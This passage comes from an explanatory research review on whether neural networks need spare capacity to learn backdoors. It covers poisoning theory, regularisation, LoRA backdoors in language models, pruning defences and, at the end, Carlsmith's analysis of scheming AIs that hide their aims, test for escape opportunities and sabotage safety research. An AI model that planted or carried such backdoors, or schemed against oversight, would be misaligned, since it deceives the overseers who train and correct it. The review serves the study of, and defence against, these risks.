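| VOC12 | Generated trigger | 70.1% | 93.7 | 93.4 |

The attacks differ by only 2.1 points overall on VOC07 and 2.4 on VOC12, but by 18.7 and 20.8 points in the source category. That one category out of 20 accounts for a little under half of the overall gap, so the object-combination attack also lowered clean accuracy somewhat in other categories.

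This comparison is also the best evidence that a well-chosen trigger can reduce the damage each false label does, since both attacks used the same poisoning rate. However, the generated trigger's success rate was 20 points lower on VOC07 and 15 points lower on VOC12, so some of the trade-off remained.

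## Must a network have spare capacity to hold a backdoor?

A network needs spare capacity to learn a backdoor without losing any clean accuracy. Most neural networks have plenty, because clean data don't determine how they should treat many unusual inputs. When experimenters regularise a network more strongly or make it smaller, the backdoor usually fails before clean accuracy drops much.

### Memorisation capacity

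In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) define spare capacity exactly for problems with two labels. They assume that the learner chooses from a set of classifiers $\mathcal{H}$, that one of these, $h^*$, labels every input correctly, and that training finds a classifier with no training errors whenever $\mathcal{H}$ contains one. They also require that the trigger not change an input's true label.

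Take $k$ separate groups of inputs, $X_1, \dots, X_k$, and give each group a single label, $b_i$. The learner can memorise the groups on top of $h^*$ if, for every possible choice of labels, $\mathcal{H}$ contains a classifier $h$ with

$$h(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[h(x) = h^*(x)\right] = 1,$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of clean data. The memorisation capacity is the largest $k$ for which this is possible.

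For a backdoor, the groups are sets of triggered inputs. Manoj and Blum prove that an attack can succeed if the capacity is at least 1 and that no attack can succeed if it is zero. The second result follows almost directly from the definition of capacity. The correct classifier $h^*$ already gives triggered inputs their true label, so if the capacity is zero, no classifier can give them all the attacker's label and still classify clean data perfectly. A capacity of $k$ lets an attacker install $k$ different backdoors at once.

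### An example in three dimensions

Suppose inputs have three coordinates ($d = 3$), but clean data vary in only two of them ($s = 2$) and the third is always zero. The true label is the sign of $x_1$, and $x_1$ lies between 1 and 5 for positive examples and between −5 and −1 for negative ones. A linear classifier with weights $(1, 0, 0)$ gets every clean input right.

An attacker wants positive inputs labelled negative and uses a trigger that adds 1 to the third coordinate. The weights $(1, 0, -6)$ achieve this:

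$$\text{clean score} = x_1 - 6 \times 0 = x_1, \qquad \text{triggered score} = x_1 - 6 \times 1 = x_1 - 6.$$

The scores of clean inputs do not change. The score of a triggered positive input falls to between −5 and −1, so the classifier labels it negative.

Manoj and Blum show that the memorisation capacity of linear classifiers in this setting is at least $d - s$, which is 1 here. The attacker may not need to know which directions are unused, because a random trigger direction works with high probability if the data have enough dimensions compared with $s$.

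This backdoor takes no capacity from the clean task. The third weight multiplies zero for every clean input, so its value doesn't affect clean accuracy.

Now suppose that clean data can occur anywhere in a three-dimensional region around the origin. Only one linear boundary through the origin labels all of them correctly, so the memorisation capacity is zero. The VC dimension of the set of classifiers, the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way, is still 3, but the clean data now use all of that flexibility.

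A more flexible learner can have spare capacity even when clean data fill the whole space. Manoj and Blum consider points on a line from 0 to 1, where the correct label switches $s$ times and the learner can use up to $d$ switches. Changing the label of one isolated point takes two extra switches, so the spare capacity is at least $(d-s)/2$, rounded down. With one true switch and five available, the learner can memorise at least two such points.

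The definition allows no loss of clean accuracy, so the theorems can establish whether a backdoor can exist without reducing that accuracy, but not how much other backdoors would reduce it. In clean-image attacks, every backdoor reduces clean accuracy, because ordinary photographs already contain the trigger.

### Why more clean data needn't require more poison

When the capacity is at least 1, the number of poisoned examples that Manoj and Blum need for their guarantee is proportional to

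$$\frac{V + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

where $V$ is the VC dimension, $\varepsilon$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee doesn't hold. In the three-dimensional example, an ASR of 90% with 95% confidence requires about $(3+3)/0.1 = 60$ poisoned examples, multiplied by a constant that the theorem leaves unstated.

The formula for the number of poisoned examples needed doesn't include the size of the clean set. A classifier that fits enough randomly chosen poisoned examples will very probably give the attacker's label to most other triggered inputs, whatever else it has to fit. Adding clean data reduces the number of classifiers that make no training errors, but the spare capacity guarantees that at least one remains. The poisoned share of the data can therefore shrink towards zero as the clean set grows.

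This agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding that backdooring a language model takes a near-constant number of poisoned documents, but the theorem can't predict that number. The VC dimension of a modern network is in the millions or more, so the guarantee would require more poisoned examples than CIFAR-10 has images. The theorem also assumes that training fits every example, however rare, which a short training run may not do.

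### How regularisation removes spare capacity

Limiting the size of the weights can make an unused direction useless to the attacker. In the example, clean inputs lie at least 1 unit from the boundary, and weights of length 1 are just long enough to give every clean input a score of at least 1 with the correct sign. If the learner can't use longer weights, the rule $(1,0,0)$ uses the full length and leaves none for the third coordinate. Manoj and Blum prove a general version for triggers no longer than the distance between the clean data and the boundary. With enough clean and poisoned examples, no classifier within the limit fits the whole training set by the required margin.

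Most training procedures penalise large weights instead of forbidding them. Suppose that 1% of the training set is poisoned, that $x_1$ is spread evenly over its range, and that training minimises the average of $\max(0, 1 - y f(x))$ plus $\lambda\|w\|^2$. If $\lambda$ is large enough to keep every score below 1, the best weights are simply the average of label times input, divided by $2\lambda$. For $\lambda = 10$, this gives

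$$w_1 = \frac{0.99 \times 3 - 0.01 \times 3}{20} = 0.147, \qquad w_3 = \frac{-0.01 \times 1}{20} = -0.0005.$$

Clean accuracy is still 100%, because only the sign of the score matters. The ASR is zero, because the trigger lowers the score by only 0.0005 and the smallest score of a positive input is 0.147, so the change is too little to flip any label. With almost no regularisation, the same learner could reach 100% on both.

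Poisoning more data or using a longer trigger counteracts the penalty. If a share $r$ of the data is poisoned and the trigger has length $\tau$, the trigger lowers the score by $r\tau^2/2\lambda$. The length is squared because a longer trigger produces a larger weight in training and is then multiplied by that weight at test time.

### Learning curves for backdoors

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor learning curves*, found much the same pattern in experiments. They trained classifiers to minimise

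$$L(\text{clean data}, w) + \beta\,L(\text{poisoned data}, w) + \lambda\,\Omega(w),$$

where $\Omega$ is a penalty on large weights. At $\beta = 0$ the classifier ignores the poison, and at $\beta = 1$ it gives poisoned examples the same weight as clean ones. The backdoor learning curve shows how the loss on triggered test images falls as $\beta$ rises. A steep early fall means that the classifier learns the backdoor even when the poisoned examples count for little.

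Most of the classifiers were linear models or support vector machines with a radial kernel, which compare each input with stored training examples. Each distinguished two classes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 or Imagenette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet), using 1,500 training images and 500 test images. For CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, the classifiers used features from a pretrained network instead of raw pixels.

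Cinà and colleagues tested many regularisation strengths and poisoned 1%, 10% or 20% of the data. They also doubled the width of the patches on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and raised the maximum intensity of a full-image pattern on Imagenette from 10 to 75. Weaker regularisation, more poison and larger or more visible triggers all made the curve steeper. In flexible classifiers, the loss on clean images stayed almost constant even with a lot of poison.

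With strong regularisation, many classifiers kept high clean accuracy and failed to learn the backdoor. This happened over a narrower range of settings when the trigger was larger or more visible. One sentence in the paper attributes the effect in linear classifiers to weak regularisation, but this contradicts the rest of the paper and is probably a mistake. At 95% accuracy, a test with 500 images can't reliably detect a drop of less than about 2.7 points, so strong regularisation may still have slightly reduced clean accuracy.

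### Do classifiers become more complex when they learn a backdoor?

Cinà and colleagues also measured how much the weight vector's length and direction changed as $\beta$ rose. In linear classifiers, the vector usually grew longer. This happens in the example above because adding the backdoor changes the weights from $(1,0,0)$ to $(1,0,-6)$, which increases the length from 1 to about 6.1.

In a linear classifier trained on MNIST, the new large weights appeared in the bottom right corner, where the trigger was. That corner is black in clean images, so its pixels closely resemble the unused dimension in Manoj and Blum's theory.

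The kernel machines could learn the backdoor without their weights growing when the kernel responded only to close neighbours and regularisation was weak. With a broader kernel, they behaved more like linear models, and their weights had to grow. Linear classifiers for the digits 5 and 2 were another exception, which Cinà and colleagues attribute to the unpoisoned classifiers already being quite complex.

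Cinà and colleagues' conclusion that a model must greatly increase its complexity to learn a backdoor is therefore too general. It fits simple models, but flexible ones may already be complex enough. The researchers didn't measure this increase in deep networks, because a weight's effect there depends on its layer.

### Results for two deep networks

One experiment tested how well two pretrained networks, ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, learned a backdoor during fine-tuning on all ten Imagenette classes.

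| Poisoning rate | Epochs | ResNet-18: ASR | ResNet-18: clean accuracy | ResNet-50: ASR | ResNet-50: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 41.6% | 95.9% | 72.0% | 97.8% |
| 5% | 50 | 52.6% | 97.4% | 80.7% | 98.8% |
| 15% | 10 | 88.0% | 95.7% | 94.4% | 98.3% |
| 15% | 50 | 88.9% | 97.2% | 95.1% | 98.9% |

The larger network did better on both tasks in every row. Tripling the poison raised the ASR greatly, especially for ResNet-18, but changed clean accuracy by at most half a point. With roughly 4,000 test images, chance could explain changes of that size. The table includes no unpoisoned networks, so it doesn't show whether a 5% poisoning rate lowered clean accuracy.

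The learning curves suggest that ResNet-50 also learned the backdoor with less weight on the poisoned examples than ResNet-18 needed. Cinà and colleagues report the curves' slopes on a compressed scale from −1 to 1, which can be converted back to the fall in loss at each value of $\beta$. At 5% poisoning and 50 epochs, giving poisoned examples a hundredth of their normal weight produced about half of the total fall in loss for ResNet-18 and more than 70% of it for ResNet-50.

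Size may not be the whole explanation. The two networks started with different pretrained features, and better features could help with both tasks. Longer training also raised both scores, so some of the smaller network's failures at 10 epochs came from too little training rather than too little capacity.

### An earlier study of regularisation

Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* that regularisation can weaken a backdoor much more than it lowers clean accuracy. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 on photographs of five kinds of flower, replacing 10% of the target class (about 2% of the whole training set) with falsely labelled pictures that had a black square. They trained 50 networks with each of four regularisation methods and 50 with none.

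Soft nearest neighbours loss, a regularisation method, adds a term to the loss based on how the network's internal representations of different classes mix. It cut the average attack success rate (ASR) from 82% to 51% with only a marginal drop in clean accuracy, though the ASR varied widely between runs. Two other methods had smaller effects. Manifold Mixup, which trains the network on blends of its internal representations, left clean accuracy unchanged but did not reduce the average ASR. The effect of regularisation therefore depends on which functions it discourages, not just on how much it limits capacity.

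Truong and colleagues also compared NasNet with NasNet-Mobile, a smaller network of the same design. With the black square trigger on flowers, ASR was 65% for NasNet and 33% for NasNet-Mobile, and clean accuracy was 87% and 83%, respectively. On CIFAR-10, the smaller network didn't always resist the backdoor better. Its ASR was lower with two triggers but higher with the other two, including a faint wave pattern, for which ASR was 79% for NasNet-Mobile and 63% for NasNet.

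### Larger models and larger adapters

Several later experiments varied the size of language models. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) used 100 poisoned examples to make models misclassify texts with a trigger phrase. The error rate of a model with 3 billion parameters was more than double that of one with 770 million, and larger models needed fewer training steps to reach the same rate. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) likewise reports that larger models learn poisoned behaviour faster on average, though the Gemma-2 family seemed to show the opposite trend.

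The pattern also appears in models that learn to match images with captions. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) varied the size of these models, up to 30 million parameters, and found that larger ones were easier to poison and gave more consistent results between runs.

A better test of capacity keeps the original model the same and varies only how much training can change its behavior. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) allows this by freezing the model and training a small set of added matrices called an adapter. The adapter's rank limits how many independent directions the change to each weight matrix can have.

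Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters of three ranks for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that detects malicious prompts. With 25 poisoned examples added to 546 clean ones, the ASR averaged 52.8% at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32. Clean accuracy was between 95.4% and 96.6% throughout. The test set had 116 examples, so that difference amounts to little more than one example, but such a small test could also miss a real drop of several points.

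In effect, the attack needed more poisoned examples at a lower rank. At rank 16, Lelle got an ASR of 45.6% with 18 poisoned examples and 56.1% with 19. Halving the rank therefore had about the same effect as removing six or seven of the 25 poisoned examples.

The rank-8 adapter probably did not lack the capacity to hold the backdoor. It has about nine million adjustable weights, and the backdoor depends on one short phrase. Lelle trained every adapter for at most 200 steps, so a lower rank may have made the backdoor slower to learn but not impossible. A 7-billion-parameter model reached an ASR of 58% with five poisoned examples, while the smaller model reached zero, which also suggests that models differ in how quickly they learn from rare examples.

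Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. LoRA was more resistant to backdoors but more vulnerable to untargeted poisoning, in which the attacker only wants to make the model less accurate. They attribute both results to the fact that LoRA tends to produce simpler functions.

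Reducing capacity is an unreliable defence. According to *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space* (2024), limiting the number of adjustable weights only partly prevents backdoors. The method needs careful tuning for each attack and works poorly against triggers such as a particular sentence structure.

### One extra unit

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analysed the smallest possible increase in flexibility. They began with a linear classifier and added one term that squares the input's value along a direction $u$:

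$$f(x) = w^{\top}x + \tfrac{b}{2}(u^{\top}x)^2 + c.$$

The clean data form two bell-shaped clouds that a linear rule separates as well as any rule can, so without poison the best value of $b$ is zero. Poisoning makes $b$ negative, and the term then pushes inputs with an unusually large value along $u$ towards the attacker's label. Poisoning thus turns a unit that the clean task does not need into a trigger detector.

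The extra unit lets the attack succeed with a weaker trigger. If the attacker poisons a hundredth as many examples, the trigger must be ten times as strong to keep the same attack success rate in the linear model, but only about three times as strong in the model with the extra unit. In both models, the loss of clean accuracy is proportional to the square of the poisoned share, so halving that share cuts the loss to a quarter.

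Seddik and Seddik checked the theory on simulated data with the same averages and variances as MNIST images of 3s and 8s. With 1% of one class poisoned, the ASR was 97% with the extra unit and 15% without it, and clean accuracy was unchanged. Their theory assumes the unit already has the best direction for detecting the trigger, rather than learning it in training. When they trained the direction as well, its overlap with the trigger was 60% to 95% of the maximum.

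### Which task gives way when capacity is short?

A network usually needs spare capacity to hold a backdoor. Poisoned examples make up a small part of the training loss, so a constrained network can leave them unfitted with little increase in loss, whereas failing to learn the ordinary task would leave nearly every example badly fitted. In the three-dimensional example, strong regularisation made the backdoor useless long before it affected any clean prediction.

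Very narrow networks can do worse at both the main task and the backdoor. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) tested a backdoor attack on a text model whose internal representations had 25, 50, 100 or 200 dimensions. The backdoor was easy to install at 100 or more dimensions and harder below that, but performance on the main task also fell. The paper attributes this fall to the model's smaller size, so it isn't evidence that the backdoor displaced the main task.

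Pruning, which removes weights from a network, has produced one apparent counterexample to the idea that a backdoor needs spare capacity. In *Quarantine*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, then repeatedly trained a network and removed its smallest weights. Both the clean task and the backdoor survived until about 90% of the weights were gone. With more than 99% removed, one network had an ASR of 94.49% and a clean accuracy of only 11.38%.

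Those figures are hard to interpret, because a broken network that labelled every image as the target class would have an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 10%. Some evidence suggests that the pruned network was still responding to the trigger. When Chen and colleagues searched for the smallest pattern that would make it classify random noise as the target class, they found a small but definite patch, whereas a network that always predicted that class would need no pattern at all.

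The backdoor may have survived, but this network was pruned after training and wasn't retrained after the final cut. When Chen and colleagues trained it for ten more steps on the same poisoned data, the attack success rate fell. A backdoor can apparently occupy a few large weights that survive pruning, but this doesn't mean that a small network would favour the backdoor over the clean task if it had to learn both from the start.

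Even when the backdoor fails, the false labels can lower clean accuracy. Liang and colleagues' results for untargeted poisoning are consistent with this, since LoRA was less robust to poisoned data that had no trigger to distinguish it from clean data.

If backdoors regularly took capacity from the ordinary task, compact networks should lose more clean accuracy than large ones. The earlier results from Wu and colleagues do not consistently show this. At a 10% poisoning rate, the patch lowered clean accuracy slightly less on the compact MobileNetV3-Large than on PreAct-ResNet18, while Blended lowered it slightly more.

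## Does a stealthier or sparser backdoor take more capacity than an obvious one?

A stealthier or sparser backdoor probably doesn't take more capacity than an obvious one, although the available experiments don't test this directly. A faint trigger or a small amount of poisoned data makes a backdoor harder to learn, but there is little sign that the backdoor takes up more of the network once learned.

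If an attack with a faint trigger does worse than one with a bright patch, one possible explanation is that detecting the faint trigger takes up more of the network's capacity and leaves less for the ordinary task. In that case, among attacks with the same ASR, clean accuracy should fall most in small networks.

Another explanation is that a faint trigger or a handful of poisoned examples may provide too weak a training signal for the network to learn the rule before training ends. If so, ASR should fall while clean accuracy stays the same.

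Overlap between triggered and clean inputs could also explain a loss of clean accuracy. If the network can't distinguish a triggered truck from an ordinary one, it gives some of each the wrong output. Clean accuracy should then fall as the overlap grows, however large the network is. The clearest case is label-only attacks, where the loss of clean accuracy rises roughly in proportion to the number of false labels.

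### Comparing attacks that work equally well

Most published tables compare attacks at the same poisoning rate but not at the same ASR. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) used 150 poisoned CIFAR-10 images for each of several attacks, and ASR was 99.9% for a patch and 89.0% for the Blended trigger. The network trained on the Blended trigger had learned less of its backdoor, so if backdoors take capacity, this one had used less. Poisoned images that a network fails to link to a trigger can also act as false labels, which distorts the comparison the other way by making the weaker backdoor appear to take more capacity.

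To match the ASRs, an experimenter has to change the amount of poison. In the same study, the Blended attack's ASR rose from 69.7% with 50 images to 81.4% with 100 and 95.3% with 300. Qi and colleagues needed 1,000 images to get a non-trivial ASR with WaNet's warp, with a pattern of faint stripes, or with a trigger that imitates a reflection. Extra poison has its own harmful effects, so a fair comparison also needs a control with the same false labels and no trigger.

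In Seddik and Seddik's theoretical analysis, clean accuracy approaches that of an unpoisoned model if the attacker uses less poison and a stronger trigger to keep ASR constant. By this account, sparser poisoning does not itself reduce clean accuracy, but it requires a more conspicuous trigger.

A few experiments happen to have nearly equal ASRs. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) trained a very narrow network, WideResNet-16-1, with 1% of the data poisoned. Qi and colleagues used ResNet-20, which is also small, and their results below are for 300 poisoned images (0.6%). In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) used ResNet-18, which has about 40 times as many weights as ResNet-20, and followed each attack's original settings. Each cell gives ASR, then clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

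| Trigger | WideResNet-16-1 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | –, 89.1% | –, 92.0% | Not given |
| Patch | 99.5%, 85.6% | 100%, 91.8% | 100%, 93.7% |
| Blended | 99.5%, 83.3% | 95.3%, 91.8% | 100%, 94.8% |
| Input-aware | 99.9%, 82.2% | 98.9%, 91.5% | 98.5%, 93.9% |

Only the outer columns seem to support the capacity explanation. In the narrow network, clean accuracy was 2.2 points lower with the Blended trigger than with the patch, and 3.4 points lower with the input-aware trigger. In the large network, clean accuracy with either trigger was no lower than with the patch. The small ResNet-20 shows almost no difference between the three triggers.

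Other results from the narrow network are also evidence against a shortage of capacity. When Li and colleagues raised the poisoning rate from 1% to 10%, the ASR of a faint stripe pattern rose from 62.1% to 99.5%, while clean accuracy went from 84.0% to 84.2%. The same increase raised the label-consistent attack's ASR from 54.4% to 99.8% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.35 points. If these backdoors needed scarce capacity, learning them so much better should have reduced clean accuracy more. At a 1% poisoning rate, clean accuracy with a conspicuous watermark was 83.5%, about the same as with Blended.

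The poisoned narrow networks scored 3.6 to 7 points lower than the unpoisoned one, but the gap is hard to attribute to poison, since ten times as much poison barely widened it and sometimes narrowed it. Li and colleagues trained the poisoned networks without data augmentation. If they trained the unpoisoned network with it, that could explain much of the gap, because augmentation added about five points in the experiments by Turner and colleagues.

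### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would vary the network's width, the trigger's magnitude and the number of poisoned examples together. For each width and trigger, the experimenters would find the number of poisoned examples that gives, say, a 90% ASR, and compare clean accuracy at that ASR. If the accuracy penalty for a faint trigger shrinks as the network gets wider, that suggests limited capacity is the cause. If the penalty stays the same at every width, overlap is more likely. If there is no penalty at equal ASR, the faint trigger only needed more examples.

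A narrow network may also be worse at detecting faint triggers, which would increase the overlap. The experimenters could check this by placing the trigger in pixels that are black in every clean image, such as the corners of MNIST images. Clean and triggered inputs would then never coincide, so a loss that appeared only in narrow networks would be better evidence of a capacity shortage.

Based on Jordan's figures for the variation between runs, the experiment would need about 35 runs for each combination of settings to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.1 points. Testing four widths, four trigger magnitudes and five amounts of poison would therefore mean training 2,800 networks, plus controls. That is feasible for small networks, since Jordan trained 60,000.

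The closest existing work varies these factors one at a time. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Nicholas Carlini and Andreas Terzis trained eight image-and-caption models at each setting. They scored each model by how much more similar its internal representations of two images became when both had the trigger. A score near zero meant the backdoor had failed. Models with 30 million parameters always scored between 5.1 and 5.9. Models with 5 million sometimes scored 5.4 and sometimes 0.3, and models with 1 million never learned the backdoor. An average over such mixed results would not describe any individual model well, which is another reason to match attack success rates.

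They also compared a patch always in the same corner with one at a random position in each training image. With 75 poisoned images among 3 million, the fixed patch scored about 2.5 and the random one almost zero. Above roughly 300 poisoned images, random placement worked much better. With enough examples, models of the same size could learn the more general rule of recognising a patch anywhere. None of the poisoned models in the study had significantly lower clean accuracy.

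Abad and colleagues found that VGG, the network with the most neurons of the four they tested, had the highest ASR at a 0.5% poisoning rate. They attribute this to its greater capacity. But ResNet and GoogLeNet reached a similar ASR at higher poisoning rates, and adding poison doesn't increase a network's capacity. Unless those networks lost clean accuracy in the process, they already had enough capacity to learn the backdoor.

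### How quickly networks learn poisoned examples

If an obvious backdoor is a simple rule, a network should learn it quickly. Li and colleagues tracked the training loss on clean and poisoned examples for nine attacks at a 10% poisoning rate. The loss on poisoned examples fell faster in all nine, and for six it was almost zero after two passes through the data. It fell more slowly for the other three, one that uses a stripe pattern and two that work on the network's internal features.

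In Li and colleagues' experiments, the patch was among the triggers the network learned fastest, whereas Wu, Chen and colleagues had found it unusually slow to learn. Li and colleagues used no augmentation, so cropping never removed the patch from a training image. This supports the earlier suspicion that cropping, not the rule, made the patch hard to learn.

Learning speed also depends on the poisoning rate. Li and colleagues found that the loss on patched images fell faster at 10% poisoning than at 5%, and faster at 5% than at 1%. The patch and the rule the network had to learn were the same each time, so the slower learning at 1% is better evidence of a weak signal than of a backdoor that needs more capacity. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* similarly reports that an auxiliary network designed to absorb the backdoor did so faster at high poisoning rates.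 At 1%, the auxiliary network also absorbed some of the ordinary task.

When very little of the data is poisoned, the network can fit poisoned images hardly any earlier than clean ones. Qi and colleagues used Li and colleagues' procedure to select the 1% of training images with the lowest loss early in training, from data with 150 poisoned images. About 21 of the 500 selected images (4.2%) were poisoned when the trigger was a patch, but only two (0.4%) were with the Blended trigger. Random selection would have found one or two. The network still learned the Blended backdoor, with an attack success rate of 89%, so a backdoor can form even when its examples aren't among the first that the network fits.

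### How many neurons does a backdoor use?

One might try to measure a backdoor's share of capacity more directly by counting the neurons it needs. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) introduced the term "backdoor neurons" for neurons that respond to the trigger. The experimenters removed neurons from one layer of a network, starting with those least active on clean images. ASR dropped sharply once they had removed 68% to 82% of the layer, while clean accuracy stayed close to its original level.

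The 68% figure mainly shows how much of the layer the clean task didn't need. It doesn't measure how much the backdoor occupied, because many of the neurons removed first had no effect on either task. A network with so many dispensable neurons is poorly suited to testing whether the two tasks compete for capacity.

Wu and Wang searched all of a ResNet-18 for the neurons that, when changed slightly, most easily produced the attacker's label. Removing about 5% of its 4,810 neurons, or roughly 240, disabled the patch backdoor. For Blended, which uses a fainter trigger, removing 233 neurons reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 0.46%. Blended therefore didn't appear to need more neurons than the patch.

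These counts are rough upper limits, since Wu and Wang note that some sensitive neurons have nothing to do with the backdoor. The number they removed for Blended ranged from 159 to 296 depending on the search settings, although removing 159 left an ASR of 65%. The number also depends heavily on which layer the neurons are removed from. In a small MNIST network, removing two neurons from the second layer reduced ASR to 0.43% and left clean accuracy at 99.04%. Removing 150 from a later layer of the same network worked less well and lowered clean accuracy to 92.48%.

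Some backdoors may have no dedicated neurons. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) tested a clean-label attack on spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. The experimenters removed the neurons least active on clean inputs until clean accuracy had fallen by four points. In three tests ASR did not change, and in the others it fell by at most 28 points, with large differences between seeds. The paper concludes that the network detects the trigger with neurons it also uses for clean inputs.

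If the backdoor shares neurons with the ordinary task, a count of separate backdoor neurons would be close to zero, but the backdoor could still interfere with that task. Sharing could equally reduce the capacity the backdoor needs, because the network reuses features it already has.

### How far triggered images separate inside the network

A network turns each image into a list of numbers before it chooses a label, and images it treats alike have similar lists. Qi and colleagues measured how far the poisoned images in the target class lay from the clean ones. If $a$ is an image's average distance from others in its own group and $b$ its average distance from the other group, its silhouette score is

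$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

A score near 1 means the groups are far apart, and a score near zero means they mix. Qi and colleagues got these averages over three runs of ResNet-20 with the 150-image attacks. Without poison, the network had a clean accuracy of 92.0%.

| Trigger | Silhouette score | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.47 | 99.9% | 91.5% |
| Input-aware | 0.44 | 97.5% | 91.8% |
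| Label-consistent | 0.40 | 93.6% | 92.1% |
| ISSBA | 0.39 | 95.3% | 91.6% |
| Blended | 0.26 | 89.0% | 91.7% |

The patch's images separate most and Blended's least, but the separation score doesn't simply follow how visible a trigger is. ISSBA's changes are hard for people to see, yet its images separate much more than Blended's. Clean accuracy doesn't follow the score either. It was lowest for the patch, but the difference was small enough to be chance, and with 300 poisoned images the input-aware attack had the lowest accuracy instead.

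A low score means that the network represents triggered trucks labelled "bird" much as it represents real birds. This overlap is compatible with a working backdoor and shouldn't harm clean accuracy. Overlap between triggered trucks and ordinary trucks should harm it, but this score doesn't measure that.

Qi and colleagues suggest that the groups separate because the network learns a shortcut based on the trigger alone, largely unrelated to the features it uses for the main task. That fits the idea that a backdoor is a small addition, but the separation is a poor measure of its size, because two groups can be far apart even if one simple feature distinguishes them.

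### Triggers that match the network's features

Some triggers need very little poison. In *Poison in the Well*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) optimised a faint full-image trigger so that a network would already represent different triggered images alike. They argue that this reduces the "burden of backdoor learning", since the network only has to attach a label to a group it can already recognise. Poisoning five CIFAR-10 images (0.01%) often gave an ASR above 99% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. In the *TARE* experiments, ten images with the ordinary Blended trigger raised ASR by only about 11 points.

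The claim is plausible, and another of their results supports it. When they optimised the trigger using a different dataset, ASR on CIFAR-10 fell to 91.3% for ResNet-18 and 85.9% for VGG-13. But they didn't measure learning speed or compare the optimised trigger with an unoptimised one at the same strength. They also didn't report how unpoisoned networks respond to the optimised trigger, so some of the ASR might not come from the five images.

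Feng and colleagues also varied the strength of the trigger on three networks. Reducing its share of the blended image from 20% to 10% cut ASR from at least 99% to an average of 39%. Clean accuracy stayed within half a point of the unpoisoned figure in every case. This is what we would expect from a weak signal, but the test could hardly have detected overlap, because even their higher poisoning rate of 0.05% would produce only 25 false labels. That is enough to lower clean accuracy by a few hundredths of a point.

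On Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy was about 3 to 7 points lower than without poisoning, despite the paper's summary that losses were at most 1% in most cases. This drop probably comes from a difference in training between the poisoned and unpoisoned networks rather than a shortage of capacity. A harder task with 200 classes does leave less spare capacity, but if that were the cause, the smaller ResNet-18 should have lost more accuracy than ResNet-34. Instead, ResNet-34 lost slightly more on average. The drop was also similar when the poisoned images kept their correct labels.

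### Would training penalise a hidden disposition?

*Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, examines whether an AI might behave well in training as a strategy for gaining power later, which Carlsmith calls scheming. Like a backdoored model, a schemer would pass its ordinary tests, but it would have to use computation to reason about when and why to hide its aims.

Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of extra reasoning. The model has to work out that doing well in training serves its longer-term goal. It has to check whether it now has a real opportunity to escape or take control, rather than a possible trap set by people. It may also try to undermine human control in the meantime, for example by sabotaging safety research, and then it has to avoid being caught. Training could penalise this extra reasoning either because it leaves less computation for earning reward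 or because the training process favours faster solutions in general.

Carlsmith estimates the extra computation a schemer needs by imagining a network that performs just under 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If deciding to behave well takes ten of those steps, and useful work can't begin until they are finished, the decision uses about 0.1% of the available computation. However, a schemer's goal might be simpler and so take less space to store. Carlsmith estimates that this would reduce the parameters needed by at most 0.0001% in a trillion-parameter model, and guesses that the extra computation matters more.

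Carlsmith calls the calculation "very initial and hazy". The burden would be smaller if the model could reason about its strategy in parallel with its task, or remember the conclusion instead of deriving it each time. But storing the conclusion would use parameters, and training might then preserve the good behaviour while removing the goal that first led to it. Whether an opportunity exists is harder to store because the answer can change with each situation.

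Whether training would respond to such small differences depends on how much inefficiency it allows, which Carlsmith calls slack. A saving of 0.1% could easily matter less than when the developers stop training or how much reasoning they let the model write out.

Backdoors give some support to the view that a hidden rule can take little capacity. Seddik and Seddik's extra unit squares a single number, and image classifiers can hold a working backdoor with no measurable loss of accuracy. Some networks can lose hundreds of neurons with little effect, so their training evidently allows a good deal of inefficiency.

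But a fixed trigger rule involves no planning. The network checks for a pattern without having to work out whether the pattern is a trap or whether waiting would be better. The attacker also supplies examples that directly reward the backdoor, while a schemer's private reasoning would have to survive without them.

Clean accuracy is also a poor measure of how much computation a backdoor uses. An ordinary image classifier does the same amount of arithmetic for every input, with or without a backdoor, so accuracy falls only if the backdoor uses something the main task needs. By Carlsmith's estimate, deciding to scheme would take a share of a model's computation comparable to about five of ResNet-18's 4,810 neurons. An accuracy test on 10,000 images would almost certainly miss the loss of that many neurons. A more relevant experiment would train models to follow a hidden rule that takes several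 steps of reasoning to apply, then compare them with ordinary models under a tight limit on computation.
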